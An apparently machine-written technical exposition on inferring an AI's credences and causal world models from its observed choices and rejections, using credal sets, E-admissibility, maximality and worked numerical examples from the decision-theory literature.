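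Suppose a treatment works for 60% of patients in group 0. A grounded AI knows this figure, but the training data don't show how often the treatment would have worked for these patients if they had belonged to group 1. The AI could believe that this rate is anything from 0 to 1, so the fairness gap lies between −0.6 and 0.4. The interval always has width 1 and contains 0, however many patients the observer sees. The observer can therefore never conclude that the AI believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is close to fair.

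This result applies to data from the training environment. An experiment that changed group membership would determine the fairness gap, but nobody can run this experiment for attributes such as ethnicity. Suppose half of the patients are in each group, the treatment works for 70% of group 1, and it would work for 60% of all patients if everyone were in group 1. The original members of group 0 would then have a success rate of (0.60 − 0.5 × 0.70)/0.5 = 0.50, and the fairness gap would be −0.10.

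The AI's behaviour puts tighter limits on its credence about harm. Treatment 1 harms a patient, compared with treatment 0, if it fails where treatment 0 would have worked. If treatment 1 has an overall success rate of 0.6 and treatment 0 has one of 0.4, the AI's credence that a random patient would be harmed is at least max(0, 0.4 − 0.6) = 0 and at most min(0.4, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4. The formula printed in the paper gives the same interval here, but it bounds the share of patients for whom both treatments work. If both treatments always worked, it would wrongly give a probability of harm of 1.

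### Three or more treatments

Bellot and colleagues define a decision as ruled out if it is not optimal in any model compatible with the data. Their test, however, requires a single alternative that is better in every compatible model, while the definition allows the better alternative to differ from model to model. E-admissibility and maximality differ in the same way, although here the models are the observer's candidates and not the AI's own credal set.

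As with those two rules, a difference can arise only with three or more decisions. The paper's proof does not show whether one does arise, because it starts from the test and constructs a model for only one pair of decisions. For the basic case of exact grounding and a known intervention, we can extend the construction to a model in which the decision in question works for every unseen patient and all its rivals fail. Every comparison then reaches its lower bound in the same model. If no rival passes the test, the decision is optimal in this model, so the definition does not rule it out either.

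The two can differ when the decisions depend on a shared unknown. Suppose another variable, W, is 0 or 1 for each patient, and the treatments do not affect it. Once the drug fixes Z at 1, treatment A works only when W = 1, treatment B works only when W = 0, and treatment C works 40% of the time either way. The AI knows these rates but not the share w of patients who will have W = 1, because the drug may change that share. If 40% of training patients had Z = 1, and half of those had W = 1, then w is between 0.2 and 0.8.

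| w | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Treatment C is never optimal, because whatever the value of w, either A or B works for at least half the patients. But C is better than A when w is 0.2 and better than B when w is 0.8, so neither A nor B is always better than C. The pairwise test therefore fails to rule out C, although the definition does. An observer who uses the test will never wrongly rule out a decision, but may fail to rule out some that the AI would never choose.

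### Recovering a model from behaviour in many environments

An observer can learn much more from an AI that performs well in many environments. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) measure performance by regret, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. They prove that if an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If its regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model, which may omit some weak causal links and whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

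The theorem makes several demands:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its utility.
- Some change in the environment would change the best decision.
- The observer sees the agent's policy under every mixture of local interventions, which alter a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing or flipping it.

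Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments. It excludes those with exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much utility varies but never its average.

The proof looks for points at which the agent changes its decision. The medical example shows how this works. Suppose the drug fixes Z at 1 with probability α and otherwise does nothing. The gap between the treatments is 0.2 without the intervention and an unknown g with it. If the AI switches from treatment 1 to treatment 0 at α = 1/3, it must be indifferent there:

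(1/3)g + (2/3) × 0.2 = 0, so g = −0.4.

An AI with a regret of up to δ might switch at a nonzero gap, but only if the gap's size is at most δ. The same switch then implies that g is within 3δ of −0.4. For δ = 0.02, the identified set is [−0.46, −0.34], and halving δ halves its width.

This does not contradict Bellot and colleagues, because the observer now sees the AI act under the intervention as well as in training. Low regret is also a strong assumption. If the AI is nearly optimal in every environment, an observer who understands the environments can already predict its choices wherever the stakes are large enough.

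A later paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), relaxes one of the demands by extending the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. But *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that results of this kind recover the model from an agent that knows which task or environment it faces. An AI in use may have to work this out from experience.

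### Recovering a model from long tasks

An observer can also keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent goals made up of sub-goals that it must achieve in order. The depth n of a goal is the largest number of sub-goals in such a sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its probability of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

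Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.07. Increasing the depth n to 401 halves it. Even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if it meets the bound for deep enough goals.

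The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent must also see the full state, have at least two actions, and always act the same way given the same history and goal.

The method again relies on a switch. Suppose the agent must try an action ten times, and its first move commits it to a goal of either at most k successes or more than k. If P = 0.3, the probability of at most two successes is 0.38 and the probability of at most three is 0.65. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than k" for k = 2 and "at most k" for k = 3. An observer who sees this switch can infer that P is between about 0.26 and 0.36. If the agent's failure rate may be as high as 0.5, it could have chosen a goal only half as likely as the other, and the range widens to about 0.20 to 0.42.

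If a goal requires only the right next state, the agent's choice shows at most which action it considers more likely to reach that state. The probability for either action could still be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent for such goals gives no useful bound on P.

The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

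*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below 1/2. An agent that chose between the two goals above by tossing a coin would have a failure rate of at most 1/2 on them, and its choices would reveal nothing about P.

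These theorems recover the actual environment's probabilities, which a competent agent's behaviour must reflect. To recover credences instead, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model. The same method and error bound then apply to that model, even if it is wrong about the world. The observer must assume that the agent has such a model and follows it closely, but need not assume grounding.

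The observer must still know the agent's goals, because, as Levine notes, behaviour alone cannot reveal both the goals and the model. The theorems also assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly, and Bellot and colleagues likewise assume unlimited data. Levine lists as an open problem how many actions an observer would need to see to recover a causal model to a given accuracy.

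## Recorded rejections under E-admissibility: a three-outcome example

In the medical example, the observer did not know which of several causal models the AI had. Now suppose that the AI's own belief state is a credal set and that it follows E-admissibility, which permits an option if at least one probability function in the set makes it the best on the whole menu. Each rejection then lets the observer rule out every function that would have permitted the rejected option, so rejections bound the credal set from above.

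Suppose the AI rejects a group of options W from a menu, and let V be the rest of the menu. Decadt and colleagues prove that a credal set fits this record exactly when, for every function p in the set and every option w in W,

there is a v ∈ V with E_p(v) > E_p(w).

The inequality is strict because a tie for best would leave w permitted. The better option has to come from V because every menu has a best option under p, and the AI can't reject that option. The better option may differ from one function to another, so the observer need not know which option made the AI reject w.

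This freedom can produce sets of an unusual shape. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) gives the example of someone who believes that a coin is unfair. An AI can express this belief in a single choice, by rejecting "no bet" when the other options are a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails, and the reverse bet. If h is the probability of heads, the expected utilities of the two bets are 2h − 1 and 1 − 2h, and that of "no bet" is 0. An AI that rejects "no bet" can have functions with h above 0.5 and others with h below it, but none with h equal to 0.5. The possible values of h still range from 0 to 1, as they did before the rejection.

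### Six options

Decadt and colleagues' main example has three possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The table gives each option's utility in each outcome.

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| v₂ | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| v₃ | 0 | 3 | −11 |
| v₄ | 0 | −7 | −1 |
| v₅ | 2 | 5 | −9 |
| v₆ | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The AI rejects v₂, v₃ and v₄ from the menu {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄}. Only v₁ survives, so it must beat each of the others under every function in the credal set:

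- v₁ beats v₂ when p₁ − p₃ > 0, or p₁ > p₃.
- v₁ beats v₃ when −p₁ − p₂ + 9p₃ > 0. Since p₁ + p₂ = 1 − p₃, this means p₃ > 0.1.
- v₁ beats v₄ when −p₁ + 9p₂ − p₃ > 0, which means p₂ > 0.1.

The functions that satisfy all three conditions form the interior of a triangle. The triangle's corners, written as (p₁, p₂, p₃), are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45).

The AI also rejects v₁ from the menu {v₁, v₅, v₆}, which leaves two survivors. Option v₅ beats v₁ when 3p₁ + 3p₂ − 7p₃ > 0, or p₃ < 0.3. Option v₆ beats v₁ when p₁ − 4p₂ + p₃ > 0, or p₂ < 0.2. Under E-admissibility each function needs to satisfy only one of these conditions, whereas under maximality the same rival would have to beat v₁ under every function. The rejection of v₁ therefore adds the condition

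p₃ < 0.3 or p₂ < 0.2.

This cuts out a smaller triangle along the edge where p₁ = p₃, with corners (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). It covers about 8% of the original triangle.

### What the separate ranges leave out

The remaining set is not convex, so the average of two functions in the set can lie outside it. The last function in this table is the average of the other two.

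| (p₁, p₂, p₃) | Value of v₁ | Value of v₅ | Value of v₆ | Fits the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.44, 0.16, 0.40) | −0.92 | −1.92 | −0.72 | Yes, v₆ beats v₁ |
| (0.36, 0.40, 0.24) | −0.04 | 0.56 | −1.04 | Yes, v₅ beats v₁ |
| (0.40, 0.28, 0.32) | −0.48 | −0.68 | −0.88 | No, v₁ is best |

Levi originally required credal sets to be convex. If we kept that requirement, the AI's set could contain either of the first two functions in the table but not both, and there would be no single largest set that fits the record.

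The rejection of v₁ removes part of the triangle but doesn't change the range of any single probability. p₁ and p₂ can still each lie between 0.1 and 0.8, and p₃ between 0.1 and 0.45, because functions close to all three corners of the original triangle remain. An AI whose credal set is the whole triangle would therefore have the same probability intervals as an AI whose set lacks the removed part, but the first would permit v₁ from {v₁, v₅, v₆} and the second would reject it.

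An observer who reports only one interval per outcome discards this information. The three intervals also allow functions such as (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which breaks the condition p₁ > p₃. Together they cover an area about 63% larger than the set that fits the record. Adding all the averages to make the set convex restores the whole triangle and cancels the rejection of v₁. It is safer to report the conditions themselves.

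No menu of two options could have revealed the missing part of the AI's set. The AI rejects one of two options only if the other has a higher expected utility under every function in the set. If two functions both give an option the higher expected utility, their average does too, so adding averages to the set never changes the AI's choices between two options.

Menus of three options can reveal even finer differences. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe two convex credal sets that are identical except that only one includes the boundary point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). No choice between two options distinguishes the sets, but a choice among these three does: a certain 0.2, a ticket that pays 1 in outcome 1, and an option with utilities of −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2. At that boundary point, all three have an expected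 utility of 0.2. At every other point in the sets, one of the first two options has a higher expected utility than the third, so E-admissibility permits the third only if the set includes the boundary point.

### Predicting a new choice

The observer can now predict how the AI will treat a menu it has not seen. Decadt and colleagues consider w₁ = (1, −3, 1), w₂ = (1, 1, −2) and w₃ = (0, 0, 0), where the numbers are the utilities in the three outcomes. The expected utilities simplify to

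E_p(w₁) = 1 − 4p₂, E_p(w₂) = 1 − 3p₃ and E_p(w₃) = 0.

Every function that fits the record has p₂ < 0.2 or p₃ < 0.3. If p₂ < 0.2, the expected utility of w₁ is above 0.2. If p₃ < 0.3, the expected utility of w₂ is above 0.1. In either case, w₁ or w₂ has a higher expected utility than w₃, so the AI must reject w₃.

The record does not rule out the other two options, w₁ and w₂, because each has a higher expected utility than the other under a probability function that fits the record. Under (0.60, 0.15, 0.25), w₁ has an expected utility of 0.40 and w₂ has 0.25. Under (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), w₁ has 0.20 and w₂ has 0.40. The paper contradicts its own argument in its concluding line, which lists w₁ and w₃ as the survivors.

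This prediction depends on the rejection of v₁, which rules out w₃ even though it left every separate range unchanged. Without that rejection, the function (0.38, 0.27, 0.35) would have fitted the record. Under that function, w₁ and w₂ have expected utilities of −0.08 and −0.05, so w₃ would have been best.

### Turning the record into linear problems

With more than three outcomes, drawing the set is impractical, but a computer can do the same work. For each rejected option w in the record, the algorithm selects one surviving option v and assumes that v beats w. This replaces every "or" with a list of linear inequalities. The algorithm then searches for a probability function that satisfies the list and makes a candidate option u best on the new menu. If it finds one for at least one selection, u stays; otherwise, the AI must reject u.

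Let d₁, …, d_m be the differences v − w for one selection, and let x₁, …, x_n be the outcomes. The problem is to find numbers λ₁, …, λ_n, none of them negative, such that

Σ λ_k d_j(x_k) ≥ 1 for every difference d_j, and

Σ λ_k (u(x_k) − a(x_k)) ≥ 0 for every other option a on the new menu.

The numbers λ_k are the probabilities multiplied by a common factor. The surviving options must strictly beat the rejected ones, but linear programming software has trouble with strict inequalities, so we scale the probabilities and require each difference in expected utility to be at least 1. For example, if we select v₅ as the rival that beats v₁, the probability function (0.60, 0.15, 0.25) gives differences of 0.35, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing the probabilities by 0.35 raises all four to at least 1. To convert a solution back into probabilities, we divide it by its sum.

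When there is no solution, a related linear problem supplies a proof. For w₃, there are two selections to check. If v₅ beats v₁, we can use

3(v₅ − v₁) + 10(w₃ − w₂) = (9, 9, −21) + (−10, −10, 20) = (−1, −1, −1).

If v₅ beat v₁ and w₃ were at least as good as w₂ under some function, the left-hand side would have positive expected utility under that function. But the right-hand side is −1 in every outcome, so no such function exists. The sum 4(v₆ − v₁) + 5(w₃ − w₁) is also (−1, −1, −1), so no function makes v₆ beat v₁ while w₃ is at least as good as w₁. Decadt and colleagues use Farkas's lemma, a standard result, to show that such weights exist exactly when the original problem has no solution.

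The same procedure tests whether any credal set fits the record. If no selection has a solution before we add a new menu, no credal set fits.

The difficulty is the number of selections, which each rejected option multiplies by the number of options that survived on its menu. In the example, this gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 problems for each candidate. A menu with three survivors and two rejected options contributes a factor of 3² = 9, so ten such menus lead to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, problems. If every menu has only one survivor, there is a single problem however long the record is. The algorithm can stop as soon as it finds a function that permits the candidate, but it must check every selection to establish that the AI rejects the candidate.

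### The largest set and its subsets

The triangle with the missing piece is the largest credal set that fits the record, but every non-empty subset of it also fits. If the AI's set contained only the probability function (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the AI would choose w₂ and reject w₁. If the set contained only (0.60, 0.15, 0.25), the AI would choose w₁ and reject w₂. If the set contained both functions, the AI would permit both options.

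The largest set gives the most cautious predictions, because removing functions from a credal set can eliminate permitted options but never add any. Decadt and colleagues call these predictions the E-admissible extension of the record. The AI rejects w₃ under every compatible set. The observer can't rule out w₁ or w₂, but this doesn't mean the AI itself is undecided between them.

Rejections alone cannot show that an AI's belief state is imprecise, because any single function in the largest set would produce all of them. The observer also needs evidence about which options the AI permits. If it permits both w₁ and w₂, its set must contain a function with 4p₂ ≤ 3p₃ and one with 4p₂ ≥ 3p₃. But a single function with 4p₂ = 3p₃ satisfies both conditions by making the options tie. To rule out a tie, the observer can add 0.01 to every payoff of w₁ in one menu and to every payoff of w₂ in another.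 If the AI permits both options in both menus, no single function can account for those permissions.

### Predictions that do not assume probabilities

*Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (Decadt, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) makes predictions of this kind from weaker assumptions. It assumes that, for each option the agent rejects, the agent strictly prefers another option on the menu. The preference ordering must be transitive, and it must favour an option that is at least as good in every outcome and better in at least one. It must also stay the same if we add the same payoffs to both options or multiply both by the same positive number. It may leave some pairs unranked and need not come from a probability function.

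In their example, a company that grows tomatoes has a large foreign order it may be unable to deliver. Each option has one payoff if the company can deliver and another if it can't. The company's strategic adviser has rejected (1, −1) and (−2, 1) from a menu that also contained (5, −3) and (3, −2), and has chosen (−4, 8) over (3, 1). The adviser then falls ill, and the company must choose from (−3, 4), (0, 1) and (4, −3).

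The choice of (−4, 8) over (3, 1) shows that the adviser prefers the difference between them, (−7, 7), to nothing. Subtracting (4, −3) from (−3, 4) gives the same difference, and subtracting (0, 1) from (−3, 4) gives (−3, 3), which is 3/7 of (−7, 7). The adviser would therefore have preferred (−3, 4) to both alternatives, and the company can work this out without estimating how likely delivery is.

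E-admissibility gives the same answer here. Let q be the probability that the company can deliver. The choice of (−4, 8) implies q < 1/2. The rejection of (−2, 1) implies either 7q > 4(1 − q) or 5q > 3(1 − q), so q > 4/11. The rejection of (1, −1) implies only q > 1/3, which is a weaker bound. The credal set therefore lies between about 0.36 and 0.5, and (−3, 4) has the highest expected utility throughout that range.

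The weaker assumptions also imply that the AI rejects w₃ in the three-outcome example. If the AI prefers v₅ to v₁, it also prefers one-third of v₅ − v₁, which is (1, 1, −7/3), to nothing, and w₂ is at least as good as that in every outcome. If it prefers v₆ to v₁, it prefers (1, −4, 1) to nothing, and w₁ is at least as good as that in every outcome. So it prefers either w₁ or w₂ to w₃.

In other cases the weaker assumptions reject fewer options. In the medical example, treatment C worked for 40% of patients, while the better of treatments A and B always worked for at least half. E-admissibility rejects C, but the weaker assumptions don't, because neither A nor B is always better than C. *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2019) discusses an additional requirement, called mixing, that removes this difference.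 Choosing between A and B by tossing a fair coin would work for 50% of patients whatever the unknown share, so an agent offered this as a fourth option would reject C. Mixing requires the agent to keep rejecting C when we remove the coin toss from the options.

De Bock proves that mixing, a version of the weaker assumptions and a continuity condition together characterise E-admissibility. The continuity condition reflects the idea that an agent that strictly prefers one option to another would accept some small loss to swap the second for the first.

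The weaker theory has the same problem with the number of selections, but Decadt, De Bock and de Cooman show how to shrink a record without losing information. In another example, a snooker expert called Roger chooses from three menus of bets on two matches between the same players. His record leads to 16 selections, which they reduce to two. The method then rejects all but three of the ten bets on a later list.

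Assuming that Roger's credences are probabilities would not have narrowed his list any further. His choices imply that the probability of the first player winning both matches is below 1/7, and that the probability of a draw is less than 0.6 times that. Each of the three remaining bets is best under some probability function that meets these conditions.

### Getting rejections from an AI

Most records of AI behaviour show which option the AI picked, but not which ones it rejected. Under the expected utility rule, this omission matters only when options tie, but it matters much more under E-admissibility.

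Suppose the AI's credal set contains only (0.60, 0.15, 0.25) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). E-admissibility permits both w₁ and w₂, but the AI has to give one answer and picks w₁. An observer who records this as a rejection of w₂ will infer that 4p₂ < 3p₃ for every function in the set, and will wrongly rule out (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). If the AI later picks w₂ and the observer repeats the mistake, the two recorded rejections will rule out every function. The AI would seem to have contradicted itself even though E-admissibility permitted both picks. Like the ticket purchase, the pick of w₁ constrains only one function in the set.

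*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) models an online shopper's behaviour by dividing the products into those the shopper chose and those the shopper rejected. This division is more reasonable if the shopper can click on as many products as they like than if they can take only one. The same applies to an AI that draws up a shortlist for a human. Leaving an option out is some evidence of rejection if the list can be any length, but if the list must have exactly three entries, the AI may have left the option out only because the list was full.

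The simplest remedy is to ask the AI which options it rules out and tell it that it may keep as many as it likes. But the answer is a self-report, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a reported probability. For example, the AI might list every option it would not pick instead of only those it rejects.

Attaching stakes to the AI's answer can make the answer less reliable. Suppose the AI may strike out options and receives one of the rest at random. Under (0.60, 0.15, 0.25), keeping both w₁ and w₂ has an expected utility of 0.325, while keeping only w₁ has 0.40. Under (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), keeping both has 0.30, while keeping only w₂ has 0.40. Keeping both is not the best policy under either function, so an AI that applied E-admissibility to this decision would strike out an option that E-admissibility permits.

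An observer could instead give the AI a default option and tell it to switch only if it rejects the default. If v₁ is the default and the AI switches to either v₅ or v₆ when both are available, the observer can record a rejection of v₁. Switching to v₅ would not count as a rejection of v₆.

This works only if the AI keeps any default it permits. To test that, the observer could tell the AI that an event has a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and offer a bet on it at even odds. If the AI adopts that whole range as its credal set and follows the instruction, it should keep the default, whether that is the bet or "no bet". Asking the same question many times might also reveal which options the AI permits, but only if it eventually picks every option it permits.

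## The same choices under expected utility, E-admissibility and maximality

In the three-outcome example, the observer assumed that the AI followed E-admissibility. If we keep the same data and change only the rule, we can reach quite different conclusions.

### Two prices for one ticket

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if an event E occurs, and an AI buys it at a price of 0.3 but declines it at 0.4. All payoffs are in units of utility. Under the expected utility rule, the AI's credence in E is at least 0.3 and at most 0.4, so the identified set is [0.3, 0.4].

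If the AI has a credal set instead, let q be the probability that a function in the set gives to E. The lowest and highest values of q are the AI's lower and upper probabilities of E, and we assume that functions in the set attain both. E-admissibility and maximality agree on menus of two options, so one calculation covers both rules. The purchase requires at least one function with q ≥ 0.3, and the refusal requires at least one with q ≤ 0.4. The upper probability is therefore at least 0.3, and the lower probability is at most 0.4.

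This conclusion is much weaker, because the two choices rule out only credal sets that lie entirely below 0.3 or entirely above 0.4. The sets [0, 1], [0.05, 0.35] and [0.35, 0.95] all fit.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed an additional assumption, inertia, under which an agent keeps its status quo unless an alternative is better under every function in its credal set. Schervish and colleagues call an option favorable if it is the only permitted choice when the alternative is "no bet". If an AI has inertia and its status quo is to decline, it buys only favorable tickets. The purchase at 0.3 then implies that every q is above 0.3, and the refusal at 0.4 implies that at least one q is 0.4 or less. The lower probability must lie between 0.3 and 0.4, while the upper probability could be anything from the lower probability to 1.

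Tickets against E would bound the upper probability. Suppose the AI also buys a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if E does not occur, but declines it at 0.5. Then 1 − q is above 0.4 for every function and at most 0.5 for at least one, so the upper probability is between 0.5 and 0.6. A credal set of [0.35, 0.55] would fit all four decisions.

A single credence of 0.45 would also explain these choices if the AI disliked betting enough to give up 0.1 to avoid it. After subtracting that 0.1, each of the two purchases would have an expected net gain of 0.05, and each ticket it declined would have an expected net loss of 0.05. Raising the stakes can separate the two explanations. The AI with one credence buys a ticket that pays 10 on E and costs 4, because its expected net gain is 4.5 − 4 − 0.1 = 0.4. The AI with the credal set and inertia declines the ticket, because it has an expected loss of 0.5 under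 the set's lowest probability for E. This test fails if the dislike of betting grows in proportion to the stakes.

Reversing the original answers gives a record in which the AI declines the ticket at 0.3 and buys it at 0.4. The table compares the two records.

| Rule | Bought at 0.3, declined at 0.4 | Declined at 0.3, bought at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Credence in [0.3, 0.4] | No credence fits |
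| E-admissibility or maximality | Upper probability at least 0.3, lower at most 0.4 | Upper probability at least 0.4, lower at most 0.3 |
| Inertia, with declining as the default | Lower probability between 0.3 and 0.4 | No credal set fits |

No single credence can explain the reversed answers, but any credal interval that contains [0.3, 0.4] can. Inertia can't explain them, because buying would require every q to be above 0.4 and refusing would require at least one to be 0.3 or less. An observer who sees these answers has to decide whether the AI made a mistake or has an imprecise belief, and assuming inertia would rule out the second explanation.

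### A sure amount that is never best

The difference between E-admissibility and maximality appears on larger menus. Suppose the AI can take a bet that pays 1 if E occurs, a bet that pays 1 if E does not occur, or a sure 0.45. Their expected utilities are q, 1 − q and 0.45, where q is the probability of E. Either q or 1 − q is at least 0.5, so the sure amount is not best under any probability function. If the AI takes it, the choice is inconsistent with expected utility for every credence and with E-admissibility for every credal set.

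Maximality allows the choice if neither bet is better than the sure amount under every function in the credal set. For the bet on E, this means that some function must have q ≤ 0.45. For the bet against E, some function must have 1 − q ≤ 0.45, or q ≥ 0.55. The set [0.2, 0.8] meets both conditions, but [0.3, 0.5] does not, and neither does any single credence. If the observer knows that the AI follows maximality, this one choice shows that its belief is imprecise.

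*Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, discusses a version of this menu with a sure payoff of 0.4 and probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75. Maximality permits all three options, E-admissibility permits only the two bets, and the maxmin rule permits only the sure payoff.

Now add a fourth option, which is to toss a fair coin and take the bet on E if it lands heads and the bet against E if it lands tails. The expected utility is

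0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5,

whatever q is. This is higher than 0.45 under every function, so maximality now rejects the sure amount as well. An AI that took the sure 0.45 from this menu would violate all three rules.

If the AI picks the coin toss, its credence under expected utility must be exactly 0.5, because otherwise one of the bets would be better. Under E-admissibility, its credal set must include 0.5 but may include other values. Under maximality, the set needs only one value at or below 0.5 and one at or above it, so it could be {0.2, 0.8}.

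Seidenfeld and colleagues trace the effect of the coin toss to a theorem by David Pearce. If an option is not best under any probability function, some random mixture of the options on the menu is better than it in every state. Here, any mixture that gives the bet on E a weight between 45% and 55% is better in every state. Schervish and colleagues report a related result by the statistician Peter Walley. If the menu includes every mixture and the credal set is closed and convex, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options.

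An observer who assumes maximality therefore has to know whether the AI could randomise. An AI that can call a random number generator might treat the coin toss as an option even if the experimenter did not list it.

The observer also has to know that the payoffs are in units of utility. Suppose they are amounts of money instead, and the AI values an amount x at √x. With a credence of 0.5, each bet is worth 0.5 to it, and the sure amount is worth √0.45 ≈ 0.67. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would then take the sure amount. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using a single prize and replacing the sure amount with a 45% chance of winning it, such as a draw from an urn in which 45 of the 100 balls win. Under expected utility, the value of a chance at one fixed prize is proportional to its probability, however risk-averse the AI is. Seidenfeld and colleagues use options of this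 kind in their proofs.

### What choices and rejections imply

E-admissibility requires a single function that supports an option against every rival, while maximality allows a different function for each rival. Maximality therefore permits every option that E-admissibility permits, as De Bock notes.

An observer therefore learns less from a choice under maximality than under E-admissibility. Any credal set that could have led to the choice under E-admissibility could also have done so under maximality, and other sets may fit as well. But a rejection leaves fewer compatible sets under maximality, because any credal set that leads to a rejection under maximality also leads to one under E-admissibility, but not the other way round.

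The sure 0.45 illustrates both halves:

| Record from the three-option menu | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chooses the sure 0.45 | No credal set fits | The set has a value of at most 0.45 and one of at least 0.55 |
| The AI rejects the sure 0.45 | Every credal set fits | The set lies wholly above 0.45 or wholly below 0.55 |

The rejection is uninformative under E-admissibility because every credal set would have led to it. Under maximality, it rules out any set that spans 0.45 to 0.55.

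In the record of Decadt and colleagues, the rejection of v₁ meant under E-admissibility that each function in the credal set must satisfy

p₃ < 0.3 or p₂ < 0.2,

with v₅ beating v₁ in the first case and v₆ in the second. Under maximality, one of these conditions must hold for every function in the set.

For example, (0.44, 0.16, 0.40) satisfies only the second condition, and (0.36, 0.40, 0.24) satisfies only the first. An AI whose credal set contains both functions would reject v₁ under E-admissibility but permit it under maximality.

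The earlier rejections of v₂, v₃ and v₄ have the same implications under both rules, because v₁ was the only survivor on that menu. They confine the credal set to a triangle. E-admissibility then leaves a single largest compatible set, which covers about 92% of the triangle. Maximality leaves two largest sets, one with p₃ < 0.3 that covers about 82% of the triangle and one with p₂ < 0.2 that covers about 27%. The AI's credal set must fit inside one of these two, but the recorded choices don't determine which.

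De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, treat rejecting an option as a statement that at least one other option is strictly better. If there are several candidates, the statement joins them with "or". Under maximality, one particular rival is better under every function, and the "or" reflects the observer's ignorance of which one. Under E-admissibility, the "or" can describe the AI's own beliefs, because different functions may rank different rivals above the rejected option.

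Changing the rule does not always change the predictions. On the later menu of w₁, w₂ and w₃, maximality also rejects w₃. If p₃ < 0.3 throughout the set, w₂ always beats w₃, and if p₂ < 0.2 throughout the set, w₁ always beats w₃.

An observer who knows only that the AI follows one of the two rules can interpret its choices using maximality and its rejections using E-admissibility. The observer then draws the weaker of the two possible conclusions from each choice and rejection, so the result holds under either rule. It may be only an outer bound, because it can include credal sets that would not produce the whole record under either rule.

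### What unlimited data would show

Suppose the observer could present any menu and see every option the AI permits, instead of only the one it picks. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that under E-admissibility, every pair of different credal sets could then be distinguished by at least one finite menu, which may differ from pair to pair.

Their proof constructs a menu for each probability function. To test whether the credal set includes q = 0.2, the observer offers

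- a sure 0.2;
- a bet that pays 1 if E occurs;
- a bet that pays 0.25 if E does not occur.

The sure amount has expected utility 0.2, the first bet q, and the second bet 0.25(1 − q). At q = 0.2, all three are equal. The first bet is better than the sure amount if q is higher, and the second bet is better than the sure amount if q is lower. E-admissibility therefore permits the sure amount exactly when 0.2 is in the credal set. If two credal sets differ, some probability function belongs to only one of them, and choices from the menu for that function distinguish the two sets.

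An observer who sees only the AI's picks can infer that the credal set includes 0.2 if the AI picks the sure 0.2, but can't infer that the set excludes 0.2 if the AI picks either bet.

The test is also fragile, because any reduction in the sure amount would rule out choosing it under E-admissibility, whatever the credal set. A small increase makes the test more practical but less exact. A sure 0.21 is best when q ≤ 0.21 and 0.25(1 − q) ≤ 0.21, that is, when q is between 0.16 and 0.21. If the AI picks the sure 0.21, its credal set must include a value in that range.

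If an agent chooses by maximality, no amount of choice data can distinguish its credal set from the set's convex hull, which adds every weighted average of the set's probability functions. Maximality permits an option unless another has higher expected utility under every function in the set. Adding the averages never changes whether this is so, and the set and its hull therefore permit the same options on every menu.

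E-admissibility distinguishes the credence sets {0.2, 0.8} and [0.2, 0.8] here, but maximality does not. An AI chooses between a bet that pays 1 if E is true, a bet that pays 1 if E is false, and a sure 0.55. For a single credence q in E, the sure amount is best when q ≤ 0.55 and 1 − q ≤ 0.55, so q must be between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility therefore permits the sure amount for the interval, which contains such values, but not for the two-point set, which contains none. Maximality permits it for both sets because it requires only a value of at most 0.55 and a possibly different value of at least 0.45.

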